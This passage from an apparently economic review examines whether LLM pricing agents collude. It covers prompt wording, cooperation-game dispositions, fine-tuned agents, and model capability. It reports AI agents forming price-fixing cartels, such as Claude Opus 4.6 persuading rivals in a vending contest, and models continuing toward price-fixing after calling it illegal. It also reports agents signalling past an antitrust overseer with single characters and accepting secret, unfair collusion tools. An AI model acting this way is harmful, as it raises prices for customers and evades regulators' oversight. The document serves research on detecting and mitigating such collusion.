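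A selfish seller gains by talking its rivals into high prices whether or not it intends to keep its word, so proposing a cartel is poor evidence of a cooperative disposition. Selfish sellers should also expect betrayal here, because they know when the year ends.

### Did "whatever it takes" do the work?

The headline of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds "At All Costs". The actual wording of the instruction, "whatever it takes", is almost as strong. A model could reasonably interpret it as permission to ignore the law, or as a sign that it is playing a game in which ruthlessness is acceptable.

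Strong wording isn't necessary for collusion. GPT-4 kept prices high with an ordinary instruction to maximize long-run profit, and the agents in the LessWrong experiment formed cartels when their only stated goal was cumulative profit. Strong wording also can't fully explain the Arena results if all the competitors had the same instructions, because only Fable 5 initiated collusion in its contest. But it may make collusion more frequent or more blatant. The chief executive's note in the metal market shows that pressure can change prices a lot. Running the Arena with and without the strong wording would measure its effect.

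The threat of shutdown may instead make collusion harder to sustain. If only the most profitable agents survive, an agent gains when its rivals lose money, much as if its regard for them (λ) were negative. The threat also gives an agent a reason to propose a price floor and then undercut it, although it would be tempted to undercut even without the threat. The Arena therefore tests something different from an instruction to maximize profit alone.

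### Telling models not to collude

Asking a model whether it would collude is a weak safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no and called coordinated pricing illegal and unethical. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted during its vending run that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar schemes, including proposals to divide products or set price floors.

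In the metal market, the overseer lowered the average sale price from $90.52 to $86.24. Sellers knew they could lose their licences for colluding, and once the overseer caught them, they could send messages of at most five characters. Some still signalled with single characters, such as a downward arrow for lower prices. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the message limit. When sellers also received the chief executive's note, the overseer made almost no difference to the price.

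Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The sellers had no way to talk to each other, so Garra tested a warning without also restricting communication. Garra warned them that an antitrust regulator was watching and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties".

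In a separate treatment, Garra penalized sellers for charging above the competitive price, deducting more from their profits the further above it they charged and the longer they did so. Garra gave the models only the reduced profits and didn't tell them about the penalty. The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds, with seven runs for each combination.

| Treatment | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
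|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 |

With the profitability prompt, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price of 1.47, and the hidden penalty removed about 86 percent. With the undercutting prompt, prices were below the competitive level from the start, so there was no excess to remove. The small price rise after the warning could easily be chance with so few runs. Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47. Prices then fell below even the lower competitive benchmark for that market with either prompt.

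Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, report that GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, responds to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, which go further than a warning about penalties. Such instructions can therefore influence prices, though the Arena and the metal market suggest that they may fail when they conflict with a strong demand for profit.

### What the wording says about motive

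A model might lower its price after a warning to avoid a fine, as a selfish seller would, or because it took the warning as a request, as an obedient or law-abiding seller would. The hidden penalty tells us more about motive because the models had nothing to obey. Garra found no clear evidence in their plans that they had recognized a regulator. Their lower prices suggest that they were responding to profit, as a seller that cared only about profit would.

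Keppo and colleagues varied the patience of DeepSeek-R1 agents, telling some to maximize profit over a long horizon and others to focus on immediate profit. Two patient agents charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged almost exactly the competitive price. Regard for rivals would have raised prices even among short-sighted agents, by 16 percent at a λ of 0.5 in the market of Calvano and colleagues. The short-sighted agents showed no sign of such regard, although some regard for buyers could have cancelled it out.

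Fish and colleagues found no such effect when they told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always better than later profit. The average price with the undercutting prompt stayed at 1.69. But a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 would also prefer earlier profit, and is patient enough to sustain the monopoly price. The instruction may even have drawn the models' attention to the future, since their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before.

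Changing a sentence or two of instructions changes these models' behaviour, even when the stated goal stays the same, whereas a lasting disposition shouldn't depend on such small changes. DeepSeek-V3.1 charged well above the competitive price with one prompt and below it with the other. At the lower price, each seller could have earned more by raising its price slightly, so the model wasn't maximizing profit there either. The wording seems to affect which strategy a model tries, such as keeping prices steady or pursuing sales, more than how much weight it gives its rival's profit.

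Language models are nevertheless a weaker counterexample than Q-learning programs to the claim that collusion requires a cooperative disposition. Their training may have taught them to expect restraint from others and to reciprocate it, and a prompt that mentions only profit doesn't erase those habits. Fish and colleagues leave open what in GPT-4's training made it avoid price wars. It could be textbook economics, which a selfish seller could also use, or a more general reluctance to provoke conflict.

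## Does an AI agent's cooperativeness predict its collusion?

If training has made a language model reluctant to provoke conflict, that reluctance should also appear in the games economists use to measure people's dispositions. Researchers can score models in those games, have them set prices, and see whether the more cooperative models charge more. There is reason to worry that they might. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of methods for sustaining cooperation between language models, warns that agents who cooperate with each other but disregard everyone else's interests may be colluding.

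### One model with three dispositions

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, ran the most direct test so far. They made two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted). Each version was trained on 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves before the other, with worked calculations of the best choice.

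The selfish agent aimed only to maximize its own payoff. The other agent followed a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. This Kantian agent gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy.

Unmodified GPT-4o and the two new agents then played three kinds of one-off game: the same prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to give the other player money, which then grows, and the other player decides whether to return some of it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other rejects it. The table compares the models with 112 people who played the same games in an earlier experiment.

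| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after the other defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: gives money back | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
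| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The second row, the measure that Kölle and colleagues used to sort students, is the cleanest test of disposition. GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. When defecting would have doubled its payoff from 45 points to 90, it still cooperated 90 percent of the time, while people did so 15 percent of the time. When simply told that it was purely self-interested, it returned cooperation every time. An instruction to maximize profit may therefore leave a model's cooperative habits in place.

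GPT-4o's scores also depend on wording. After the other player had defected, it cooperated 95 percent of the time with the instructions originally written for human participants, compared with 2 percent with different wording.

The selfish agent was selfish in some choices but not others. It always cooperated when moving first, which was a mistake given how it expected the other player to respond. In one ultimatum game, it always rejected a split that gave it 15 points and the proposer 85, even though rejecting left both with 10.

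### The prices they charged

Lu and colleagues then put pairs of agents in the standard two-seller market, using the profitability and undercutting prompts Fish and colleagues wrote for GPT-4. Each combination ran three times for 300 rounds. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds. The competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

| Seller and rival | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
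|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Selfish against selfish | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Kantian against Kantian | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Selfish against Kantian | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Kantian against selfish | 1.683 | 1.490 |

GPT-4o charged the most with either prompt. The selfish agents came second, and with the undercutting prompt their average was almost exactly the competitive price, although individual prices varied widely around it. The Kantian agents returned cooperation 89 percent of the time but charged less than the selfish agents with both prompts. Greater cooperativeness therefore went with higher prices when GPT-4o was compared with the selfish agents, but not when the Kantian agents were.

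The prompt mattered at least as much as the disposition. Switching prompts changed prices by 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.25 for the selfish agents and 0.20 for the Kantian ones. The largest price gap between any two kinds of agent with the same prompt was 0.199, slightly less than the smallest of these changes.

### What a Kantian seller should charge

In theory, a Kantian seller should charge more than a selfish one. Let π(p, r) be a seller's profit when it charges p and its rival charges r. A seller that gives weight κ to the Kantian rule chooses p to maximize

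(1 − κ) π(p, r) + κ π(p, p)

Suppose both sellers charge the same price and one considers raising its own slightly. Let A be the effect on a seller's profit of raising its own price, and B the effect on its profit of its rival raising price. The first term changes by (1 − κ)A. The second changes by κ(A + B), because the Kantian rule imagines both prices rising together. The seller is content with its price when these changes cancel out:

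A + κB = 0

Raising its price changes a seller's own profit by A and its rival's by B, so a seller that puts weight λ on its rival's profit sets its price where A + λB = 0. A Kantian seller's condition is the same when κ equals λ, so in a single round two Kantian sellers charge the same price as two sellers that put that weight on each other's profit. With κ at 0.5, the value in the training examples, the price is 1.71. A fully Kantian seller would charge the monopoly price, because that is the price it would want both sellers to charge.

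The agents didn't learn their assigned preferences perfectly. Lu and colleagues estimated the weights that best fit each agent's choices in the games, including a weight for guilt, which is how much an agent dislikes earning more than the other player.

| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

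Guilt also discourages undercutting. At the monopoly price, a small cut raises a seller's profit by some amount x and lowers its rival's by about the same amount, so the seller gets ahead by 2x. A seller with a guilt weight of at least 0.5 therefore won't make the cut, even in a single round. GPT-4o's guilt weight is high enough by itself. The Kantian agent's falls just short, but its Kantian weight makes the cut unattractive enough that it shouldn't undercut either. The selfish agent should. These estimates therefore predict that both GPT-4o and the Kantian agent would charge more than the selfish agent. GPT-4o did, but the Kantian agent charged less.

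### Why were the Kantian agents cheapest?

Lu and colleagues suggest that pricing below the competitive level fits a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That is plausible only if "everyone" includes the buyers. In the training examples, the moral payoff was what an agent would earn if both players used its strategy, and nobody else was involved. But the examples also included the phrase "the right thing to do", which the model may associate with treating customers fairly.

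This explanation fits the Kantian agents' price with the undercutting prompt. They charged 1.44, which is what sellers should charge if they care half as much about their rival and about buyers as about themselves. But the same agents charged 1.64 with the profitability prompt, so a fixed regard for buyers can't explain both prices. At most, it could explain why they charged less than the selfish agents with each prompt. Economists have run games with people in which cooperation between two players hurts a third. Running such a game with the Kantian agents would show whether they give outsiders any weight.

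The agents' expectations don't explain the low prices. The Kantian agents predicted that another player would return cooperation 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for the selfish agents. If these expectations carried over to pricing, the Kantian agents should have been the most confident that a rival would keep its price high.

Fine-tuning may instead have changed how the agents behave in general. Both new versions charged less than GPT-4o, although their training pushed their preferences in different directions. The Kantian agents also rarely changed their prices once they had settled on one, so their averages may depend heavily on where they happened to settle. Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning also made the model harder to talk out of its safety rules and improved its scores on a test of social bias, though the training examples covered neither.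 Training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas could therefore also affect pricing in ways unrelated to anyone's payoff. Training a third version on equally long calculations with no moral or selfish content would help separate these general effects from those of the preferences.

The mixed pairs offer only slight support for the theory. The Kantian agent charged a little more than its selfish rival, as the theory predicts for a seller with some regard for rivals. At their average prices with the profitability prompt, the selfish agent would earn about 7 percent more than the Kantian one. But the theory also predicts that replacing one of two selfish sellers with a Kantian one will raise prices, and with that prompt prices fell.

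The whole pattern could also be due to chance. Each average comes from three runs, and each seller's 20 prices in a run are not independent. If the three kinds of agent priced alike, their average prices would still fall in the same order with both prompts one time in six.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones can behave very differently. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. Both returned cooperation about 1 percent of the time. The pricing experiment didn't include these models. Adding them would be a simple way to check whether models that cooperate less also charge less.

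### Cooperation across companies and generations

Comparing existing models avoids the side effects of fine-tuning, but those models differ in many ways besides cooperativeness. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The models scored similarly in games of coordination and competition but very differently in ten cooperation games, which included four prisoner's dilemmas and several games about sharing a common resource. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, at 71.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano least often, at 1.5 percent.

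Some of that gap reflects the opponents. The cheaper models played one another as well as simple programmed strategies, while the most advanced models played only the programmed strategies, once in each game. When Opus 4.6 responded to a move, its opponent had just cooperated 72 percent of the time, compared with half the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. But Opus 4.6 was also more likely to return cooperation, doing so 93 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 2 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

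Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how often a model cooperates. Even so, rates varied widely among models from the same developer, from 1.5 to 54 percent for OpenAI and from 8 to 57 percent for Google. Cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that updates its pricing software could therefore get an agent that is much more or less cooperative.

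Most of these games had a known length of ten rounds. Since a selfish player gains nothing by cooperating in the last round, behaviour in that round distinguishes models with similar overall scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, well above the 10 to 20 percent typical of people. By this measure, Opus 4.6 has the stronger cooperative disposition, while Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour looks more like calculation.

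Opus 4.6 also persuaded all three of its competitors in the Vending-Bench Arena contest to fix prices. Its regard for the other player in a game evidently didn't stop it from forming a cartel at customers' expense, though a selfish seller might have done the same.

### Does the ranking match prices?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* measured pricing by four model families, and its ranking roughly resembles Affonso's. Claude and Gemini sellers earned most of the available monopoly profit, DeepSeek sellers earned much less, and GPT sellers earned none. In Affonso's cooperation games, the closest equivalents of these models scored 40 percent (Claude), 57 percent (Gemini), 31 to 37 percent (DeepSeek) and 1.5 percent (GPT).

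Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano were tested in both studies. The resemblance also depends on measuring collusion by profit. GPT-5 Nano's average price in the four-seller market was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and it earned little because so many buyers left. So the model that almost never cooperated charged some of the highest prices. It seems to have priced badly, which is little evidence of how much it cared for its rivals.

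Keppo and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample. When they told pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers to be patient, the sellers charged 57 percent more than the competitive price, even though GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6 percent of the time in Affonso's games. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated nearly six times as often in those games, but pairs of DeepSeek-R1 sellers told to be patient charged only 22 percent more than the competitive price. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

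GPT-5 Mini's behaviour may be due to the games having a known last round, which the market lacked. Selfish players should defect when they know which round is the last, but patient ones can sustain high prices when they don't know. A model that scores low on cooperation in a ten-round game may therefore be reasoning carefully about its own interest, and could be quite capable of collusion. Games without a known end would be more like a market, but too similar to provide a separate measure of disposition.

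### Accepting an unfair advantage

Another way to measure a model's tendency to collude is to offer it a tool for colluding and see whether it accepts. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, put language models in two four-player games, a card game about bluffing and a game about sharing a renewable resource. They offered a player either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

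Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer no longer called the tool unfair, while still keeping it private and exclusive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted this offer.

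The instruction to win explains only some of this. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling players to maximize survival and points, ten of the twelve models responded almost exactly as before. GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, but it accepted the hints 14 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which had always accepted both, accepted the channel 68 percent of the time and the hints 24 percent. Raising ethical concerns in the offer had a larger effect on the bigger models, which then accepted at most 16 percent of the time.

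Players used the channel much as a cartel would. Zeng and Rudzicz tested four small models in the bluffing game, and nearly three quarters of the secret messages included a promise not to challenge the partner's bluffs. The partners' challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 percent, and their average score roughly tripled.

Four of the models also appear in Affonso's study, so their cooperation scores can be set against their response to the offer.

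| Model | Cooperation rate | Response to the offer described as unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | Always refused |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | Always accepted |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | Always accepted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | Accepted at least 98% of the time |

Claude, the most cooperative of the four models, was the only one to refuse. If cooperativeness made models more willing to collude, Claude should have been the most likely to accept. However, Claude also refused two tools that were available to everyone on equal terms, so its refusal may reflect caution about the offers in general more than concern for the players it would have harmed. Qwen accepted the fair tools and refused only the unfair ones, which is better evidence of concern for other players, but Affonso didn't test that version of Qwen. Accepting a secret tool in a game is also quite different from charging high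 prices in a market.

### The four combinations

Language models now provide at least one case of every combination of disposition and pricing, if collusion means any price above the competitive level.

| | Prices above the competitive level | Prices at or below the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative in games** | GPT-4o with both prompts; Kantian agents with the profitability prompt; Claude Opus 4.6 in the vending contest | Kantian agents with the undercutting prompt |
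| **Uncooperative in games** | Selfish agents with the profitability prompt; GPT-5 Mini when told to be patient | Selfish agents with the undercutting prompt |

The bottom left case is the most relevant to whether collusion requires a cooperative disposition, but neither entry there is as clear an example as the Q-learning programs. The selfish agents still showed about as much guilt as people do, and GPT-5 Mini's low score comes from a different study with different instructions. The top right case suggests that a cooperative disposition isn't sufficient for collusion, but the evidence comes from three short runs, and the same agents charged well above the competitive price when the prompt changed.

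Apart from the explicit cartel that Opus 4.6 formed, the only evidence in the left column is high prices. Lu and colleagues didn't force any agent to cut its price, so it is unclear whether the others would have punished a cut. If collusion requires rewards and punishments, the table has no confirmed case of tacit collusion by cooperative or uncooperative language models.

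## Do more capable players collude more?

GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, but it charged high prices once Keppo and colleagues told it to be patient. Its skill at pursuing its own profit may explain those prices better than goodwill does. If that holds generally, the most capable agents are the most likely to collude, whatever their disposition.

Skill includes at least three abilities: foresight, predicting what a rival will do, and finding more profitable replies. They don't all favour collusion. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.92. A seller with foresight can see that retaliation would cost it more than undercutting earns, and a seller that predicts well knows whether to expect retaliation. But if the rival would keep charging 1.92, a seller that is good at finding better replies will discover that undercutting in every round earns 22 percent more.

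Foresight and prediction therefore help sellers collude, while skill at finding better replies can break collusion, but only if a better reply exists. A patient seller has no better reply to a rival that plays grim trigger. So more capable sellers should collude more where threats work, and less where high prices survive only because nobody has noticed that undercutting is profitable.

### People sorted by intelligence

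Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the idea on people. Students at the University of Warwick took a reasoning test and came back two days later to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters grouped high scorers separately from low scorers without telling anyone how they had chosen the groups. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 units, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12.

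In the main version, each round had a 75 percent chance of leading to another. Selfish players can sustain cooperation in this game whenever that chance is above 8 percent. At 75 percent, cooperating is worth trying for anyone who thinks their partner is at least 16 percent likely to reciprocate.

High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally in their first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring ones. In the last five games, low scorers still always defected in 44 percent of cases, although they would have earned 28 percent more with a strategy such as tit-for-tat.

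Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to lapses. Low scorers more often defected right after both players had cooperated, which earns 2 extra units immediately but puts later gains at risk. Small differences in how often players lapse add up over several rounds. If each player lapses in 1 percent of rounds, a cooperating pair has a 94 percent chance of cooperating for three more rounds. If each lapses in 10 percent, the chance is 53 percent. High scorers also punished defection, if anything, more strictly.

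Intelligence mattered when players had to weigh an immediate gain against a larger loss later. The gap between high and low scorers vanished in a game where breaking off cooperation brought no immediate gain. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, both kinds of group cooperated little, apart from one high-scoring session that Proto and colleagues treat as an anomaly. Kindness alone doesn't explain the gap, since high scorers were no more likely than low scorers to say that they cooperated because it was right or felt nice.

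Proto and colleagues sorted other participants by personality. Groups that scored high on agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of that difference disappeared with experience. Conscientious groups cooperated less than others, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious and cooperating risks betrayal.

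This seems to conflict with Kölle and colleagues' finding that prosocial groups kept cooperating far more than selfish ones, although both did equally well on a reasoning test. The payoffs may explain the difference. In the Warwick game, defecting on a cooperator gains a player 2 units and reduces the partner's payoff by 36, so placing a weight (λ) of 0.06 on the partner's payoff is enough to prevent it. Most people probably care that much, so differences in kindness would explain little of the variation in cooperation. In Kölle and colleagues' game, preventing defection takes a λ of 0.67. The two-price market is closer to the Warwick game, since a λ of 0.14 stops a seller from undercutting.

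Mixing people of different ability helped the low scorers. Cooperation was about 14 percent lower in low-scoring groups than in mixed ones, while high-scoring groups did about as well as mixed ones. Proto and colleagues suggest that able players taught the others by responding consistently. But Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because high scorers trusted low-scoring partners less. Being able to predict a rival's behavior therefore helps collusion only when the player expects the rival to cooperate.

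### Better learning programs

Some of the most efficient learning programs compete. In their study of online optimization algorithms, Bichler and colleagues prove this for "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never choose a price whose average past profit is clearly below another's. Roughly, both sellers' algorithms eventually stop using any price that is never a best reply. In the two-seller market, this moves them down from the monopoly price through successive best replies until only prices at or near 1.47 remain.

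These algorithms are good at finding better replies, but they compare average profits without considering how today's price will affect what the rival charges tomorrow. Their competitive prices therefore don't show that a seller with all three abilities would compete. *Collusion by mistake* doesn't show this either. In that study, more sophisticated algorithms exploited Q-learning programs that seemed to collude. According to Bichler and colleagues' summary, the Q-learning programs also stopped colluding when they explored enough, which suggests that their high prices weren't sustained by an effective threat.

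A fairer test uses a program that pursues long-run profit. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, included one called PPO, a widely used method that directly adjusts its behaviour to increase total reward over time. Each of seven algorithms played every algorithm, including itself, for ten million rounds. The sellers' products were identical, and buyers would pay up to 0.36 for a unit that cost 0.10 to make. PPO ended at or near the competitive price in five of its seven pairings, including the one against itself. Aiming for long-run profit evidently doesn't guarantee that a program will learn to collude, even with far more practice than any firm could give it.

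Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, report contrary results. They replaced the Q-learning table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike instead of learning about each one separately. This let each program take the last ten rounds into account, which would require a table with more than 10²³ rows. In the market model of Calvano and colleagues, pairs of programs with networks reached collusive prices faster than pairs with tables, and a longer memory sped them up further.

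Speed removes one obstacle to collusion, but Grondin and colleagues also found that better learners exploit worse ones. When two ordinary Q-learning programs explored for different lengths of time, the one that explored longer ended up with more profit because it was still learning after its rival had settled.

They then built a newcomer that learned from a market's past prices before entering it and gave more weight to fresh data when its profits fell. One version maximized only its own profit and quickly learned to exploit an incumbent whose strategy was fixed. When the incumbent temporarily dropped its price to just above the competitive level, this newcomer followed at once and later adapted again. Another version reached a collusive outcome just as quickly, but its objective also gave weight to the incumbent's market share. This is close to programming it to care about its rival, so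 the result doesn't show that skill alone leads to collusion.

Better learning might also stabilize collusion by preventing needless price wars. In Green and Porter's model, sellers start a price war whenever demand is weak because they can't rule out cheating. Dorner discusses the argument that algorithms could distinguish a rival's honest response to falling demand from an attempt to take customers. A seller that could do this reliably would punish only real cheating.

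### Language models that reason

A language model no longer has to be a leading one to collude, though that seemed necessary when Fish and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion from a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with only 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger versions behaved similarly. Collusion may require some capability, but additional capability seemed to add little.

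Language models can predict a simple rival quickly. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after no sale. From the third round on, Gemini charged the same price as the rule. The two split the sales, so the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the 0.36 ceiling by round 21.

Gemini earned 130 per round at the ceiling, but it would have averaged about 185 if it had alternated between undercutting the rule by one step and matching it, because each matched price would have sent the rule's price back up. Buyers would have paid 0.347 instead of 0.36. So a better reply can change who gets the profit without bringing back competition.

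A stronger opponent did bring prices down. Gemini played against an algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm stayed one or two steps below Gemini's high price and took 71 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 rounds. Gemini kept its price high for about 200 rounds despite being undercut, then stopped, and both prices fell to about 0.19. That is still above the competitive range, which ends at about 0.13.

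Letting a model reason at length before it answers could strengthen any of the three abilities. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as both sellers. One seller saw every past price and the other saw a summary. Without reasoning, both charged the ceiling in almost every round and shared the profit equally. With reasoning, the market price was still 0.34, but one seller took 96 percent of the profit. When both reasoning sellers saw every past price, they took turns undercutting and restoring the high price, and the market price averaged 0.29. Reasoning seems to have helped the sellers find better replies, though each result comes from a single run.

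Studies of cooperation games disagree about whether reasoning makes models cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less to a shared pool than other models. In Affonso's games, reasoning made almost no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 percent without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with reasoning and 28.5 percent without it.

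How a model responds to its partner may matter more for collusion than how often it cooperates. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models react more strongly to their partner's strategy than other models do, and that their explanations often include correct payoff calculations. In a game where cooperating was always in a player's own interest, the reasoning models cooperated every time, while models without reasoning did not. A seller that calculates payoffs correctly and reciprocates its rival's behavior has much of what tacit collusion requires, even if it is less generous.

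### Refining the instructions

A firm can also improve a pricing agent by rewriting its instructions. Tian (2026) automated this in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*. Two language models set prices in several simulated markets, while another model read the full records, wrote strategic advice for both sellers, and revised it three times. Tian required this model to keep the advice general and forbade it to use the advice to pass secrets.

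Prices were already above the competitive level before the first revision, and total profit didn't change significantly afterwards. But prices became steadier, the sellers shared the profit more evenly, and each came closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The last change was statistically significant by the third revision (p = 0.03), which is modest evidence because Tian tested more than one measure over several rounds. The advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding equal prices.

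The sellers behaved much the same in new markets with different demand. When Eschenbaum and colleagues moved Q-learning programs to new markets, the programs' strategies did not carry over, because they were learned from the behavior of one particular rival. Written advice carries over more easily because it can describe a strategy in general terms.

However, the two sellers shared an adviser that saw both firms' records and gave them the same guidance. If each firm revised its own instructions to raise its own profit, the revisions might encourage undercutting instead. Tian's experiment shows that better advice can make collusion more stable between sellers who share it, but it does not show that a seller seeking only its own profit would arrive at the same advice.

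### What a capability score could predict

*Who Leads and Who Collects* seems to count against the idea that capability drives collusion, though the models it tested aren't equally capable. It used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning off or at its minimum, in markets where all four sellers ran the same model. The collusion index still ranged from 0.79 to −0.15. The models' prices, a rough guide to capability, differ by a factor of 20. The table gives the price per million input tokens (word fragments).

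| Model | Price per million input tokens | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | $0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 Nano | $0.05 | −0.15 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Gemini and DeepSeek. With four models, a match at least this close would occur by chance one time in six, so the study neither supports nor refutes the capability hypothesis.

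Some of the low scores look like failures of skill. GPT-5 Nano's plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices. Even Gemini got stuck at its opening price of 3.00 in 4 of 20 runs, earning less than half the competitive profit. It described this in its notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A capability score might predict which models avoid such mistakes and could therefore sustain a profitable high price if they tried.

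Capability is less likely to predict whether players will try to collude. Affonso's models scored between 0.54 and 0.90 on strategic depth, which includes anticipating what other players will do, but their cooperation rates varied much more. Which developer made a model explained its cooperation better than its size or its ability to reason did.

The prices a model sets depend on how a firm uses it, not just on how capable it is. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash as both sellers in two set-ups. When the sellers saw every past price, including their rival's, and named one price per round, buyers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade. When the sellers instead saw summaries of their own results and updated a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, buyers kept 95 percent. Further tests in the market of Calvano and colleagues suggest that the information mattered most. Hiding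 the rival's price or summarizing the past each cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half, while changing only the form of the answer left prices at the monopoly level.

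## Does it matter whether sellers run the same model?

In most experiments with pricing programs, every seller runs the same one. Real competitors may buy their software from different companies, which might prevent collusion. If prices stay high because the programs are identical, then sellers who share a supplier can keep prices high without being cooperative or making an agreement.

### How copies can coordinate

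Sellers that want high prices but can't talk to each other have to settle on the same price. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. For example, if two people win a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, random choices would match 1 percent of the time, but people often match by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

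*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on tasks of this kind. The models often matched each other's choices at least as well as people did. Reasoning for longer didn't help, but models from the same family matched more often than a mixture of families. One reason is that different options stand out to different players. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

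Copies of the same model share quirks, such as a preferred opening price. In the four-seller markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, every seller running Gemini opened at 3.00 and every seller running Claude opened at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Sellers with the same model therefore matched prices before they saw any data. But both prices were above the monopoly price of 2.05, so the price they matched on was not the most profitable one.

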